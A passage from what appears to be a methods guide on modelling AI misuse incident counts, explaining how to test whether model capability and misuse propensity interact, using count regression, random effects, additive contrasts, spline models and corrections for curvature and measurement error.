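Any of these tests will work poorly with a small number of systems, especially if few of them score close to the suspected threshold. If that threshold is 70 and the nearest models score 55 and 85, a sudden jump at 70 would fit the records as well as a steep but smooth rise between 55 and 85.

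## Fit the continuous interaction model

An analyst who has an incident count, a session count and two continuous scores for each model version can put the whole test into one equation:

log(expected incidents) = log(sessions) + b₀ + b₁C + b₂P + b₃CP

Sessions are in units of 10 million. C is the capability score and P is the misuse propensity score. The analyst standardises both by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so a version with C = 1 is one standard deviation more capable than average.

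### What each term does

The log(sessions) term is an *offset*, meaning its coefficient is fixed at 1. It makes expected incidents proportional to use. At a rate of 2 incidents per 10 million sessions, a version with 25 million sessions should have 5. Modelling the rate directly would give zero incidents in 4 million sessions the same weight as zero in 400 million. The analyst can check this proportionality by estimating the coefficient instead of fixing it. A value of 0.8 would mean that heavily used versions have fewer incidents per session.

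Abraham and colleagues fitted a model of this form to 103 months of deepfake incidents, with log exposure as the offset. Their predictors were time, time squared and Google searches for "deepfake". A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.121). The model has no term for capability or propensity. A misuse model would need both, along with terms for harm domain and quarter.

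The coefficient b₀ is the log of the rate for a version that is average on both traits. The coefficient b₁ is the effect of capability on the log rate, but only at average propensity. *Interactions, polynomials, and splines*, a guide to interpreting such models, explains that the coefficient on one variable is its slope when the other variable is zero. At propensity P, the slope for capability is b₁ + b₃P.

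Both single-trait terms should stay in the equation even if their p-values are high. Without b₁C, the model would force capability to have no effect at P = 0 and effects of opposite sign above and below it. The fit would then depend on where the analyst set zero on the propensity scale, and b₃ would absorb any effect capability has by itself.

With both terms in the model, moving a predictor's zero point changes some of the reported coefficients but not the predictions. Suppose b₁ = ln 2, b₂ = ln 3 and b₃ = ln 0.75, matching the doubling, tripling and ratio of 0.75 used earlier. At average propensity, one more standard deviation of capability then doubles the incident rate. Moving the zero for propensity to one standard deviation below average changes b₁ to ln 2.67. Moving it to three standard deviations above average changes b₁ to ln 0.84, and a careless reader would conclude that capability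 lowers the incident rate. All three versions predict the same rates and give the same b₃ with the same p-value.

Centring still helps because it makes b₀, b₁ and b₂ describe systems near the middle of the data. Scaling changes the size of b₃, which now refers to steps of one standard deviation, but not its p-value. Averages shift with new releases, so the analyst should reuse the original averages and standard deviations in later updates.

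### Counts and zeros

The simplest model for counts is the *Poisson distribution*, which applies when incidents occur independently at a steady rate. Its variance equals its mean, so a version with 5 expected incidents has a standard deviation of about 2.2. Misuse counts probably vary more than that (*overdispersion*), because one criminal group may open dozens of accounts and versions with identical scores may differ in ways nobody measured.

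Ignoring overdispersion makes the results look too certain. *A demonstration of modeling count data with an application to physical activity* describes a simple correction. The analyst divides a goodness-of-fit statistic by the residual degrees of freedom, and a ratio above 1 indicates overdispersion. The analyst then multiplies the standard errors by the square root of the ratio. For the deepfake incidents, the ratio was 1.85, so the Poisson standard errors would have needed to be 36% larger.

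Abraham and colleagues instead switched to the *negative binomial* distribution, which adds a parameter α for the extra variation:

variance = mean + α × mean²

With α = 0.5, a version with 5 expected incidents has a standard deviation of 4.2. Although 0.5 fitted better, they set α at 1.5 because they needed rougher residuals to detect changes over time. Testing for synergy doesn't require rougher residuals, so the analyst should estimate α from the data.

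Choosing the wrong distribution for the outcome can distort the standard errors, and it can also make an interaction appear where none exists. *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) links misspecified outcome models to such false findings.

A large number of zeros doesn't by itself require a special model. In the self-driving data, 57% of months had no recorded incidents, but a Poisson distribution with the same monthly mean of 0.62 predicts zeros in 54% of months. The variance of 0.75 was only slightly above the mean, and a negative binomial model barely improved the fit. *A generalized Poisson regression analysis of determinants of early neonatal mortality*, a study of infant deaths in Ethiopia, notes that apparently excessive zeros may disappear once the predictors identify a group with very low expected counts. Systems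 with low capability and low misuse propensity should be such a group. At 0.25 incidents per 10 million sessions, a version with 10 million sessions has a 78% chance of recording no incidents.

The analyst should therefore compare the number of zeros in the data with the number the fitted model predicts. If the data still contain far more zeros than predicted, a *zero-inflated* model may help. *Evidence for overdispersion in the distribution of malaria parasites and leukocytes* explains that such models assume two processes, one that produces only zeros and another that produces ordinary counts. Here the first process could represent developers that never disclose misuse. But the model might also assign safe systems to that process, which would remove the low-rate systems that the test needs as its baseline.

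### Versions are not independent

Versions of one model share training data, refusal methods and often the same monitoring team, so they tend to resemble each other. In Romanou, Grandury and colleagues' *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge in 91 languages, four variants of a model called Tiny Aya scored between 34.9% and 37.0%. Open-weight models as a whole ranged from 34.7% to 67.3%. Incident rates probably cluster in the same way, and *random effects* allow for it:

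log(expected incidents) = log(sessions) + b₀ + b₁C + b₂P + b₃CP + u + v

Here u is a shift shared by all of a developer's versions, and v is a further shift shared by the versions within one model family. Both average zero, and the analyst estimates how widely each varies. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study of models' answers to questions about AI risk, similarly used random effects for developers and for models within developers. *AI Cartography* (2026) took a similar approach for the people who contributed models to a benchmark collection.

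Clustering can greatly reduce the information in the data. Suppose five developers have eight versions each, and unexplained differences in the log rate have a correlation of 0.5 within a developer. For a trait that hardly varies within developers, the 40 versions provide as much information as about 9 independent ones (40 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5)). Extra quarters add even less information. A version observed for eight quarters has eight rows but only one capability score and usually one propensity score, so it needs its own random effect.

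Random effects also stabilize the estimates for versions with little data by pulling them towards the group average, which is called *partial pooling*. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used partial pooling in an analysis of 54 AI models and 13 agent frameworks because many combinations had few observations.

The standard model assumes the developer shifts are unrelated to the scores. If developers with weak refusals also disclose little misuse, the assumption fails and b₂ will be too low. One remedy is to give each developer a separate fixed intercept. This compares versions only with others from the same developer, which removes any constant difference in disclosure. But a developer with one version then adds nothing to the estimates of the traits' effects, and most developers' versions may vary too little in propensity to add much. I would be wary of a result that appeared under only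 one of these models.

### Four rates from one fitted model

Return to the invented coefficients, with a baseline of 2 incidents per 10 million sessions for a version that is average on both traits. The model predicts these rates for versions one standard deviation above or below average:

| | Low propensity (P = −1) | High propensity (P = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability (C = −1) | 0.25 | 4 |
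| High capability (C = 1) | 1.78 | 9 |
| Incidents added by capability | 1.53 | 5 |
| Ratio, high to low capability | 7.1 | 2.25 |

For example, the rate for high capability and low propensity is 2 × 2 ÷ 3 ÷ 0.75, or 1.78. The last step divides by 0.75 because CP is −1 in this case.

Capability adds over three times as many incidents when propensity is high as when it is low, even though it multiplies the rate by much less. The additive contrast is 9 − 1.78 − 4 + 0.25, or 3.47 extra incidents per 10 million sessions. The rate for the version with both traits would be 5.53 if the effects added and 28.4 if they multiplied. The predicted rate of 9 lies between the two, so b₃ is negative and additive synergy is positive.

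Buis (2010), in *Stata tip 87*, shows the same disagreement in survey data on American women. A college degree added 0.47 to the odds of having a high-status job for white women and 0.36 for black women. But the factor by which a degree multiplied the odds was about 1.5 times as large for black women, because their odds without a degree were lower. Buis argues that both descriptions are accurate and answer different questions. His point usefully corrects advice that treats the product coefficient as meaningless.

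### Why the sign of b₃ does not settle additive synergy

A little calculus shows why. Write μ for the incident rate, so that μ = exp(b₀ + b₁C + b₂P + b₃CP). The slope of the rate as capability rises is:

∂μ/∂C = μ(b₁ + b₃P)

Additive synergy means that this slope gets steeper as propensity rises. Propensity appears twice in the expression, once inside μ and once in the brackets, so the product rule gives two parts:

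∂²μ/∂C∂P = μ(b₂ + b₃C)(b₁ + b₃P) + μb₃

= μ[(b₁ + b₃P)(b₂ + b₃C) + b₃]

This *cross-derivative* is the additive contrast for very small steps. Integrating it over the square whose corners are the four versions in the table gives the same contrast of 3.47.

If b₃ is zero, the expression reduces to μb₁b₂, which is positive whenever both traits raise the rate. A log-rate model without a product term therefore assumes additive synergy and can't test for it. If an analyst drops b₃ because it isn't statistically significant and then reports synergy from the simpler model, that finding comes partly from the model's form.

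If b₃ is negative, additive synergy remains as long as the product of the two slopes exceeds the absolute value of b₃. At the average of both scores, that product is ln 2 × ln 3, or 0.76. Additive synergy would disappear there only if b₃ fell below −0.76, a multiplicative ratio of 0.47, and the invented b₃ is −0.29.

Like the sign of RERI, the sign of the cross-derivative can depend on the starting point:

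| C and P both equal | Incident rate | Value in square brackets | Cross-derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 22.8 | −0.23 | −5.15 |

The sign changes when both scores are about 1.12 standard deviations above average. The model can predict this reversal even where it has no data, so it matters a lot whether any deployed system scores that high on both traits.

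Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, point out that an interaction effect in a nonlinear model can have the opposite sign to the product term. Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd (2012), in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, give a formula that also covers log models, and warn that the usual significance test on the product coefficient doesn't test the cross-derivative. For count models, Kiefer, Wilker and Mayer (2024), in *Interactions between latent variables in count regression models*, call the interaction that remains when b₃ is zero a "natural interaction". McCabe, Halvorson and colleagues wrote *Modglm*, software that calculates the cross-derivative for every observation in a Poisson or negative binomial model, with or without a product term.

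Researchers often overlook this. *Nonlinear Interaction Effects* (Mize, 2019) examined 53 articles from a leading sociology journal, of which 50 used only the product coefficient to assess an interaction's significance.

As a check on the log form, the analyst can fit a second count model in which the effects add:

expected incidents = sessions × (a₀ + a₁C + a₂P + a₃CP)

Here a₃ measures additive synergy directly. The model may predict negative rates or fail to converge, so it makes a poor main analysis. But if its contrast for the same four versions is very different from the main analysis's, the result depends more on the choice of equation than on the incidents.

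### Intervals for the additive contrast

The additive contrast combines all four coefficients, so its confidence interval takes an extra calculation. There are three common ways to do it.

The *delta method* works out how much the contrast changes when each coefficient changes slightly, and combines those sensitivities with the uncertainty in the coefficients:

variance of the contrast ≈ gᵀVg

The vector g holds the contrast's sensitivities to the coefficients, and the matrix V holds the coefficients' variances and covariances. In the example, the sensitivities to b₀, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are 3.47, 10.97, 6.53 and 15.03. If the standard errors are 0.075, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.075, and the estimates are uncorrelated (in real data they seldom are), the standard error of the contrast is 1.72. Its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 6.8, entirely above zero, while the interval for b₃ runs from −0.43 to −0.14,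 entirely below zero.

The delta method produces a symmetric interval, but exponentials tend to make the uncertainty lopsided. With *posterior draws*, the analyst fits a Bayesian model, which produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients, and calculates the contrast for each set. If the draws followed normal distributions with the standard errors above, the middle 95% of the contrasts would run from about 0.4 to 7.3, and about 99% would be positive.

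The *bootstrap* resamples the data, refits the model each time and takes the middle 95% of the resulting contrasts as the interval. Knol and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for their blood pressure data. For steps of five years of age and two BMI units, the multiplicative ratio was 0.99 (interval 0.98 to 1.01), which gives little sign of a multiplicative interaction. RERI was 0.14 (interval 0.04 to 0.34), which excludes zero.

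For incident data, the analyst must resample groups, not rows. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* resampled whole models, keeping all of each model's answers together. If versions from one developer are alike, the analyst should resample whole developers. But five developers allow only 126 different resamples, and some omit the one developer whose models are both capable and compliant. *A Tutorial on Interaction* notes that the methods give similar intervals in large samples and that resampling may be more accurate in small ones. With only a few developers, posterior draws are probably the better choice, provided the analyst reports how much the result depends on the assumed spread of the developer shifts.

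Radean (2023), in *ginteff*, prefers differences between defined steps to derivatives because differences are easier to explain. Kiefer and colleagues list three ways to report an interaction that varies with the scores: averaging it over the observed cases, evaluating it at representative points such as one standard deviation either side of the mean, and evaluating it at points that matter for a decision.

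With random effects, rates can be reported for a typical developer or averaged across developers. The rates so far are for a typical developer, with u and v at zero. If developers' log rates vary around that developer's with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average rate is 38% higher, because a few developers have very high rates. Averaging raises the contrast from 3.47 to 4.78 but doesn't change RERI, since every rate grows by the same factor.

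### Plot it, then report it

Plotting incidents on a linear axis shows additive synergy best. In the example, the gap between the low-propensity and high-propensity curves widens from 3.75 incidents at low capability to 7.22 at high capability. On a logarithmic axis, the same curves get closer as capability rises, because the ratio between them falls from 16 to about 5. A reader who saw only the logarithmic plot would probably conclude that the traits weaken each other's effects.

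The analyst should draw the fitted surface only near real systems. A simple way is to plot each version as a dot, sized by its number of sessions, and leave the surface blank wherever the nearest dot is more than about half a standard deviation away. Drawing a boundary around all the dots is less careful because it can enclose a large area with no dots. If the blank area includes the corner where both scores are high, the rate of 9 and most of the additive contrast are extrapolations.

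A complete report starts with the equation, the sources of the scores, and the values used to centre and scale them. It gives the numbers of incidents, sessions, versions, families and developers, because the number of rows alone would make the evidence look stronger than it is. It also gives the count distribution, the estimated overdispersion, the observed and predicted numbers of zeros, and the spread of the random effects.

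The main results are the four rates and both interaction measures, with intervals. The analyst should also report whether the contrast persists when using the additive model, giving each developer its own intercept, or letting the effect of each trait curve. All the coefficients should be published with their covariance matrix, so that readers can calculate the contrast and its delta-method interval for other pairs of systems.

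## Check that a curve is not mistaken for an interaction

The product model lets the effect of capability depend on misuse propensity, but at any given propensity it still treats incidents, or their logarithm, as a linear function of capability. If the true relationship is curved and the two traits are correlated, the product term captures part of the curvature. An analyst can then find synergy between capability and a trait that has no effect. Median splits cause the same error, and keeping the scores continuous doesn't prevent it.

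### How a curve becomes a product term

Suppose an outcome depends on x alone, with y = x². A second variable z has no effect on y but has a correlation of ρ with x, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The analyst fits the usual model:

y = a + bx + cz + dxz

For such variables, the product xz is uncorrelated with x and with z. The coefficient d is therefore the covariance of xz with the outcome, divided by the variance of xz:

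d = Cov(x², xz) ÷ Var(xz)

To find the covariance, write z as ρx plus a part unrelated to x. The average of x³z is then ρ times the average of x⁴, which is 3 for a standard normal variable, so it equals 3ρ. Subtracting the average of x² times the average of xz, which is 1 × ρ, leaves 2ρ. For the variance, the average of x²z² is 1 + 2ρ², and subtracting the squared average of xz leaves 1 + ρ². So:

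d = 2ρ ÷ (1 + ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.5, d is 0.8 even though z has no effect. This happens because xz resembles x² when x and z tend to rise and fall together. More data won't help, because the estimate converges to 0.8 as the sample grows.

Now suppose incidents accelerate with capability and don't depend on propensity. Both scores are standardised, their correlation is 0.5, and the true rate per 10 million sessions is 5 + 2C + C². That gives 4 incidents at C = −1, 5 at 0, 8 at 1 and 13 at 2. A model that adds effects and includes a product term will settle on:

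incidents per 10 million sessions = 5.6 + 2C + 0.8CP

For versions with C = 1, this predicts 8.4 incidents if propensity is one standard deviation above average and 6.8 if it is one standard deviation below. The true figure is 8 in both cases. The additive contrast across the four corners is 3.2 extra incidents, nearly as large as the 3.47 in the earlier invented example, where the synergy was real.

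A log-rate model already allows for exponential growth, so it goes wrong only if the logarithm of the rate bends. The false product term is positive when the bend and the correlation have the same sign. Here they could both be negative, because capability may well stop helping attackers beyond some level, which would bend the log rate downwards, and Jin and colleagues' data suggest that more capable models are, if anything, less willing. If the true log rate includes −0.2C² and the correlation is −0.5, a straight-line fit to the log rates gives a b₃ of 0.16, or a multiplicative ratio of 1.17, even though there is no interaction.

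### Wrong signs and hidden interactions

Omitting a curve can also reverse the sign of a real interaction. Ganzach (1997), in *Misleading Interaction and Curvilinear Terms*, simulated an outcome that rose with the squares of two predictors and had a true interaction of −1. With 1,000 cases and a correlation of 0.5 between the predictors, a model without the squares gave a significantly positive interaction in all 500 samples. By the formula above, each omitted square adds 0.8 to the product coefficient, so a true −1 appears as +0.6. When the predictors were uncorrelated, the model got the sign right every time.

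In another of Ganzach's simulations, with a stronger true interaction, more noise and a correlation of 0.7, the product term was significant in 3% of samples when the model left out the squared terms and in 96% when it included them. An analyst who finds no interaction in a model without squared terms therefore can't assume that leaving them out was the cautious choice.

Ganzach also used survey data on 7,748 young Americans to relate the years of education they expected to complete to their mother's and father's education, which had a correlation of 0.67. The product coefficient was +0.017 without squared terms, as if two educated parents reinforced each other, but −0.012 with them, as if one parent's education partly made up for the other's lack of it. Both coefficients were highly significant.

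Matuschek and Kliegl (2015), in *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects*, reanalyzed the same survey and let the effect of each parent's education follow any smooth curve. Little interaction remained (t = −1.53). So the same data support a positive interaction, a negative one or no clear interaction, depending on how the analyst models the curves.

Squared terms are enough only if the two predictors are linearly related. Matuschek and Kliegl simulated a case where z depended on the square of x, so the two were uncorrelated but strongly dependent, and the outcome depended on x³. A model with a squared term for x still found a false interaction, with an average t-statistic of 4.14. With flexible curves, the average fell to 0.34. AI systems could show a similar pattern if, say, mid-range open-weight models refused less than both weaker and stronger models. A correlation near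 zero therefore offers little reassurance unless the scatterplot also shows no pattern.

### Let the data choose the curves

For incidents, a generalized additive model (GAM) would be:

log(expected incidents) = log(sessions) + b₀ + f₁(C) + f₂(P) + f₃(C, P)

Here f₁ is a smooth curve for capability, f₂ is one for propensity, and f₃ is a smooth surface for whatever the two separate curves can't explain. The curves are *splines*, which are flexible lines that the software fits by making this total as small as possible:

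misfit to the data + λ × wiggliness

Wiggliness is the squared second derivative added up along the curve, so a straight line has none. The penalty λ sets how strongly the data must support a bend before the model fits one, and the software estimates a separate λ from the data for each part of the model. When the penalties are strong enough, f₁ and f₂ become straight lines and f₃ becomes a multiple of CP, which reduces the GAM to the ordinary product model.

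The analyst tests for an interaction by comparing the model with and without f₃. *Fitting interactions between continuous variables* (2017) suggests drawing the two fitted surfaces side by side as contour plots, which makes it easier to see what the interaction adds when the separate effects are already curved. Because the model is of log rates, f₃ represents multiplicative interaction, and additive synergy still has to be calculated from the predicted rates.

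GAM intervals tend to be too narrow because the standard calculation treats the estimated penalties as if they were known. Serrano-Serrat (2026), in *Quantities of Interest for Interactions*, recommends a bootstrap that re-estimates the penalties in every resample. He also prefers to choose the penalties by restricted maximum likelihood (REML) in smaller samples, where cross-validation tends to overfit.

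Wiecha, Harrington and colleagues (2026) offer a more formal test in *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes*. It allows flexible curves while controlling the rate of false positives, and they use a GAM to plot the results. But they designed it for normally distributed outcomes and applied it to datasets such as one of 1,693 census tracts, so it would need adapting for a few dozen incident counts.

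### The dispute over bins and kernels

Another remedy popular among political scientists comes from Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2018), in *How Much Should We Trust Estimates from Multiplicative Interaction Models?*. It addresses a different linearity assumption, that the effect of one variable (the treatment) in a product model changes at a constant rate as the other (the moderator) rises. When they re-examined 46 interactions from 22 articles in leading journals, this assumption held in only about 48% of cases. In roughly 70%, they could not rule out that the effect was the same at typical low and high levels of the moderator.

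Their *binning estimator* splits the moderator into low, medium and high groups, fits a separate line in each and reports the treatment's effect at each group's median. Their *kernel estimator* fits a line at every value of the moderator, giving most weight to nearby observations. If capability is the treatment and propensity the moderator, both methods let the effect of capability vary freely as propensity rises, but they still fit a straight line for capability within each bin or neighbourhood.

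The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn criticised the binning estimator in a 2024 post on the blog Data Colada. When y = x² and x and z have a correlation of 0.5, the estimator shows the effect of x increasing with z, as the ordinary product model does, although the data contain no interaction. For his 2024 paper *Interacting With Curves*, Simonsohn had simulated 300 scenarios with curved effects and no interaction. The straight-line model did very badly and the GAM did well. When he ran the binning estimator on the same scenarios, it gave false positives more than 70% of the time in several of them. He adds that binning reduces precision even when every effect is straight, with confidence intervals about 10% wider than a GAM's.

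Hainmueller, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)*, answered that Simonsohn had judged their methods against the wrong quantity. They take his example y = D² − 0.5D, where the treatment D and the moderator X have a correlation of 0.5. The slope of y with respect to D is 2D − 0.5. Cases with moderator value x have an average D of 0.5x, so their average slope is x − 0.5. This average does rise with the moderator, because cases with a high X also tend to have a high D, where the slope is larger. In a simulated sample of 5,000, the kernel estimator recovered this line well.

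The reply is correct about the average slope, but the ordinary product model gives −0.5 + 0.8x, which is wrong even by the standard its defenders prefer. They also accept that the kernel estimator needs a lot of data when the treatment's effect is nonlinear, and that GAMs are useful for exploration. Their main objections to GAMs are that the slope depends on which level of the treatment the analyst holds fixed, and that GAMs work poorly with many control variables. Neither objection matters much here, because any claim about synergy has to specify its starting and ending levels anyway, and a dataset of a few dozen model versions is too small for many controls.

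### Two questions about the same curve

Serrano-Serrat shows that the two camps estimate different quantities. One, which he calls the difference in conditional average marginal effects, compares the treatment's effect between groups at the treatment levels each group actually has. The other, which he calls the average interactive partial effect, compares it at equal treatment levels. The two quantities agree if the treatment's effects are linear or if every group has the same distribution of treatment levels.

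The invented incident rate 5 + 2C + C², where C is capability, shows how much they can differ. Its slope is 2 + 2C. If capability and propensity have a correlation of 0.5, versions with propensity P have an average capability of 0.5P.

| Incidents added per unit of capability | Low propensity (P = −1) | High propensity (P = 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the capability levels each group actually has | 1 | 3 | 2 |
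| At equal capability (C = 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| According to the product model | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The product model can't be used to answer either question. Serrano-Serrat also found this in European survey data on about 155,000 people, when testing whether exposure to industrial robots raised hostility to immigration more among the highly educated. This model, which assumes a straight line, gave a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, but the difference was 0.33 at actual levels of exposure and close to zero at equal levels. Robots had less effect at higher levels of exposure, and educated people were less exposed.

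The additive contrast tests for synergy between capability and misuse propensity by comparing the effect of raising capability between the same two levels at low and at high propensity. If willing systems merely happen to be on a steeper part of the capability curve, making an unwilling system willing would add nothing. Of the concepts Hainmueller and colleagues define in their reply, synergy is closest to "causal moderation", which they measure with a cross-derivative. That derivative is zero in Simonsohn's example, so his warning applies to synergy, and bins and kernels are useful mainly for exploring the data. They are also right that a causal claim of this kind would need something close to random assignment of both traits, which no curve-fitting method can provide.

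The comparison at actual levels is still useful if a regulator expects every model to gain about the same amount of capability next year. It shows whether incidents will then rise more among the compliant models or the others, which is a good basis for deciding where to put investigators, whatever the cause of the difference.

### The checks, in order

The first step is to plot capability against propensity, with one dot per model version, to see which combinations are missing. Hainmueller and colleagues give two conditions in their original paper for estimating the treatment's effect at a given level of the moderator: there must be enough cases near that level, and the treatment must vary among them. The second condition can easily fail when the traits are correlated. Suppose 40 versions have normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5. The expected number of versions more than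 one standard deviation above average in capability and more than one below average in propensity is 0.15, and there is an 86% chance of having none. If the correlation is −0.5 instead, the corner of the plot where both traits are high is probably empty.

Those off-diagonal versions distinguish a curve from an interaction. Where C and P are nearly equal, CP and C² are nearly equal too, so a dataset close to the diagonal is consistent with either. Although a plot of 40 dots can't establish that an interaction exists, it can reveal that the data lie too close to the diagonal for any later check to tell the two apart.

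Next, add b₄C² and b₅P² to the log-rate model and see what happens to b₃ and the additive contrast. This is the most useful check in a small dataset because it costs only two coefficients. It still has a price, since the squares compete with the product for the same evidence. For normally distributed scores and an ordinary regression, the share of the information about the product coefficient that survives is:

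share remaining = [(1 − ρ²) ÷ (1 + ρ²)]²

| Correlation between the scores | False product coefficient if the analyst omits x² | Information left after adding both squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 36% |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 12% |

At a correlation of 0.5, 40 versions with the squares in the model provide about as much information about the interaction as 14 would without them. The analyst should therefore look at how much b₃ changes when the squares are added, as well as its p-value. If the estimate barely changes while its interval widens, the squares have reduced power but haven't accounted for the interaction. If the estimate falls to zero or changes sign, a curve is the more likely explanation.

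Methodologists disagree about when to add curved terms to an interaction model. Rdz-Navarro and Yang-Wallentin (2020) describe one camp that would add them only with strong theoretical grounds and another that would always include them. They cite simulations in which always including them reduced false interactions but also greatly reduced power. Ganzach favors always including them, partly because theories usually predict that an outcome rises with a predictor, but not that it rises in a straight line. He also notes that a score may stretch or compress the trait it measures, which makes a straight relationship look curved. Benchmark percentages, for example, compress differences in capability when the best models all score just below 100%. Curved terms should always be included for incident data, since there is no good reason to expect straight lines.

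The GAM comes third. With a few dozen versions, each curve should have only a little freedom, perhaps three or four basis functions (the building blocks of a spline), and the surface f₃ not much more. The GAM may show a marked bend that a squared term can't fit, such as a plateau after a steep rise. But it may return straight lines only because 40 versions were too few to overcome the penalties. Serrano-Serrat's simulations used 2,000 cases each, so good performance there is little evidence of how well the GAM works with 40.

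Matuschek and Kliegl's results give an idea of how much power a test can lose by allowing flexible curves. Their test first fits the two curves without an interaction and then looks for the product in what is left over. This attributes to the curves anything they could explain, so it is a strict test but a poor way to measure an interaction. In 1,000 simulated cases with a correlation of about 0.45, a true interaction of 1 shrank to 0.45, with an average t-statistic of 3.46. Since t-statistics grow with the square root of the sample size, the same interaction in 40 cases would average about 0.7, too small to distinguish from chance. A GAM that finds no interaction in a few dozen versions is therefore very weak evidence against synergy.

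The fourth check compares how well four models predict versions left out of the fit: straight lines, straight lines with a product term, curves, and curves with an interaction. The analyst fits each model without one developer's versions, predicts that developer's incident counts, and repeats this for every developer. Leaving out single versions would be too easy a test, because a similar version from the same developer would usually remain in the data. If adding the product term improves on straight lines but curves without an interaction predict just as well, the data give no particular reason to believe in synergy.

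With five or six developers, one surprising count can decide which explanation predicts better, so a small advantage is weak evidence. Developers whose versions lie on the same diagonal as everyone else's don't help separate the two explanations, because both predict their counts equally well. If the analyst uses the comparison to choose a model, the final intervals have to account for that choice. Serrano-Serrat suggests either splitting the data, with one part used to choose the shape and the other to estimate the effect, or repeating the whole selection in every bootstrap resample. He warns that splitting may work badly with few observations, so the bootstrap is the remaining option for datasets of this size.

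The analyst should then refit the model without each version, each family and each developer in turn. In a small dataset, this check is often more informative than the confidence interval. Product terms depend heavily on extreme cases. A version two standard deviations above average on both scores has a product of 4, while one half a standard deviation above average on both has a product of 0.25. A single compliant flagship model could easily account for most of b₃. If synergy disappears when that flagship is left out, the analyst should report this and reread its incident records, but shouldn't delete it, because it may be the only evidence from the range where both scores are high and synergy would appear.

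The last step is to repeat the analysis on the other scale, because a relationship that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. In an example from Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012), a driver who speeds up from 40 to 50 km/h shortens the trip by 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h shortens it by only about 14. The same change in kilometres per hour makes a smaller difference in minutes when the driver is already going faster.

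Incident rates behave the same way. If each unit of capability doubles the rate, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, the logarithm of the rate rises in a straight line while the rate itself curves sharply upwards. A log-rate model would handle this correctly, but in an additive model without C², the curve could appear as synergy. The analyst should therefore include squared terms in both models before comparing their additive contrasts. If the contrasts are far apart, the analyst should publish both, because a few dozen versions will seldom show which model fits better.

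## Work out what measurement error does

The capability and misuse propensity scores are imperfect measures of those traits, though the analysis so far has treated them as exact. A model's capability score would change if it were given different questions, and its misuse propensity score would change if testers reworded the harmful requests. Random error of this kind mostly makes an interaction harder to detect, but other errors can create a false interaction or reverse the sign of a real one.

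### Random error and reliability

The usual assumption is that a measured score equals the true trait plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to anything else. If error accounts for 30% of a propensity score's variance, the score's reliability is 0.7.

In a linear regression with one predictor, measurement error multiplies the slope by the reliability, so with a reliability of 0.7, a true slope of 1 appears as 0.7. *mecor* (2021), which describes software for correcting such errors, calls this multiplier the attenuation factor. The slope shrinks because the highest scores are partly due to luck. The versions with those scores have a true propensity closer to average than their scores, so their incident rates are less extreme too.

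When two traits are correlated, measurement error can make some coefficients larger. As after a median split, a noisy propensity score adjusts for only part of propensity, so the capability coefficient includes some of propensity's remaining effect. *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression* (Brunner and Austin, 2009) documents how random error in predictors raises the rate of false positives. Collecting more data doesn't fix this.

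### The product is less reliable than either score

Multiplying two noisy scores compounds their errors. Busemeyer and Jones (1983), in *Analysis of Multiplicative Combination Rules*, give a formula that Bohrnstedt and Marwell published in 1978. For centred, normally distributed scores with reliabilities r₁ and r₂, independent errors and an observed correlation of ρ:

reliability of the product = (r₁r₂ + ρ²) ÷ (1 + ρ²)

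If the capability score has a reliability of 0.9 and the propensity score 0.7, their product has a reliability of 0.63 when the scores are uncorrelated and about 0.66 when ρ is 0.3. One unreliable score is enough to make the product unreliable. If the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the scores are uncorrelated, the product's reliability is 0.16, lower than that of either score.

In an ordinary regression, the product coefficient shrinks by the same factor. Models of incident data should also include squared terms, which shrink the coefficient slightly more because they absorb part of the remaining interaction effect. At a correlation of 0.3, adding them lowers the factor from 0.66 to 0.60.

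The log-rate model behaves similarly. In the invented example with a b₃ of −0.29, these reliabilities and uncorrelated scores would shrink the estimate toward zero, to about −0.18. The additive contrast between versions scoring one standard deviation above and below average would fall from 3.47 to 2.12 extra incidents per 10 million sessions. Random error therefore makes additive synergy look smaller even when the product coefficient is negative.

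Measurement error also makes a null result weak evidence that there is no interaction. Suppose a study would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction if both scores were perfectly reliable. If the two scores have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, that chance falls to about 60%, and with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 it falls to about 38%. If the analyst finds no interaction, it is useful to check how large an interaction the confidence interval still allows after correction for unreliability.

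Measurement error is guaranteed to shrink an interaction only under certain conditions. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) proves that an interaction with a randomized factor shrinks by a factor equal to the noisy score's reliability, but warns against generalizing this result to errors that depend on the outcome or the treatment. *Reverse attenuation in interaction terms due to covariate measurement error* (Muff and Keller, 2015) describes errors that inflate an interaction instead.

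Unequal reliability can create a false interaction. Suppose refusals spoil some capability tests, so capability scores have a reliability of 0.9 among willing models and 0.6 among unwilling ones. If the true slope for capability is 1 in both groups, the slopes will appear to be 0.9 and 0.6, and capability will seem to matter more in willing models.

Random error can also create a false interaction that the check for curves doesn't remove. Suppose the log rate has a curved relationship with capability and propensity has no effect. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the capability score has a reliability of 0.7, a model that includes C² will still give CP a false coefficient about a quarter as large as the true coefficient on C². This happens because the noisy C² can't account for the whole curve, and the propensity score carries some of the missing information about capability.

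### A propensity score that contains capability

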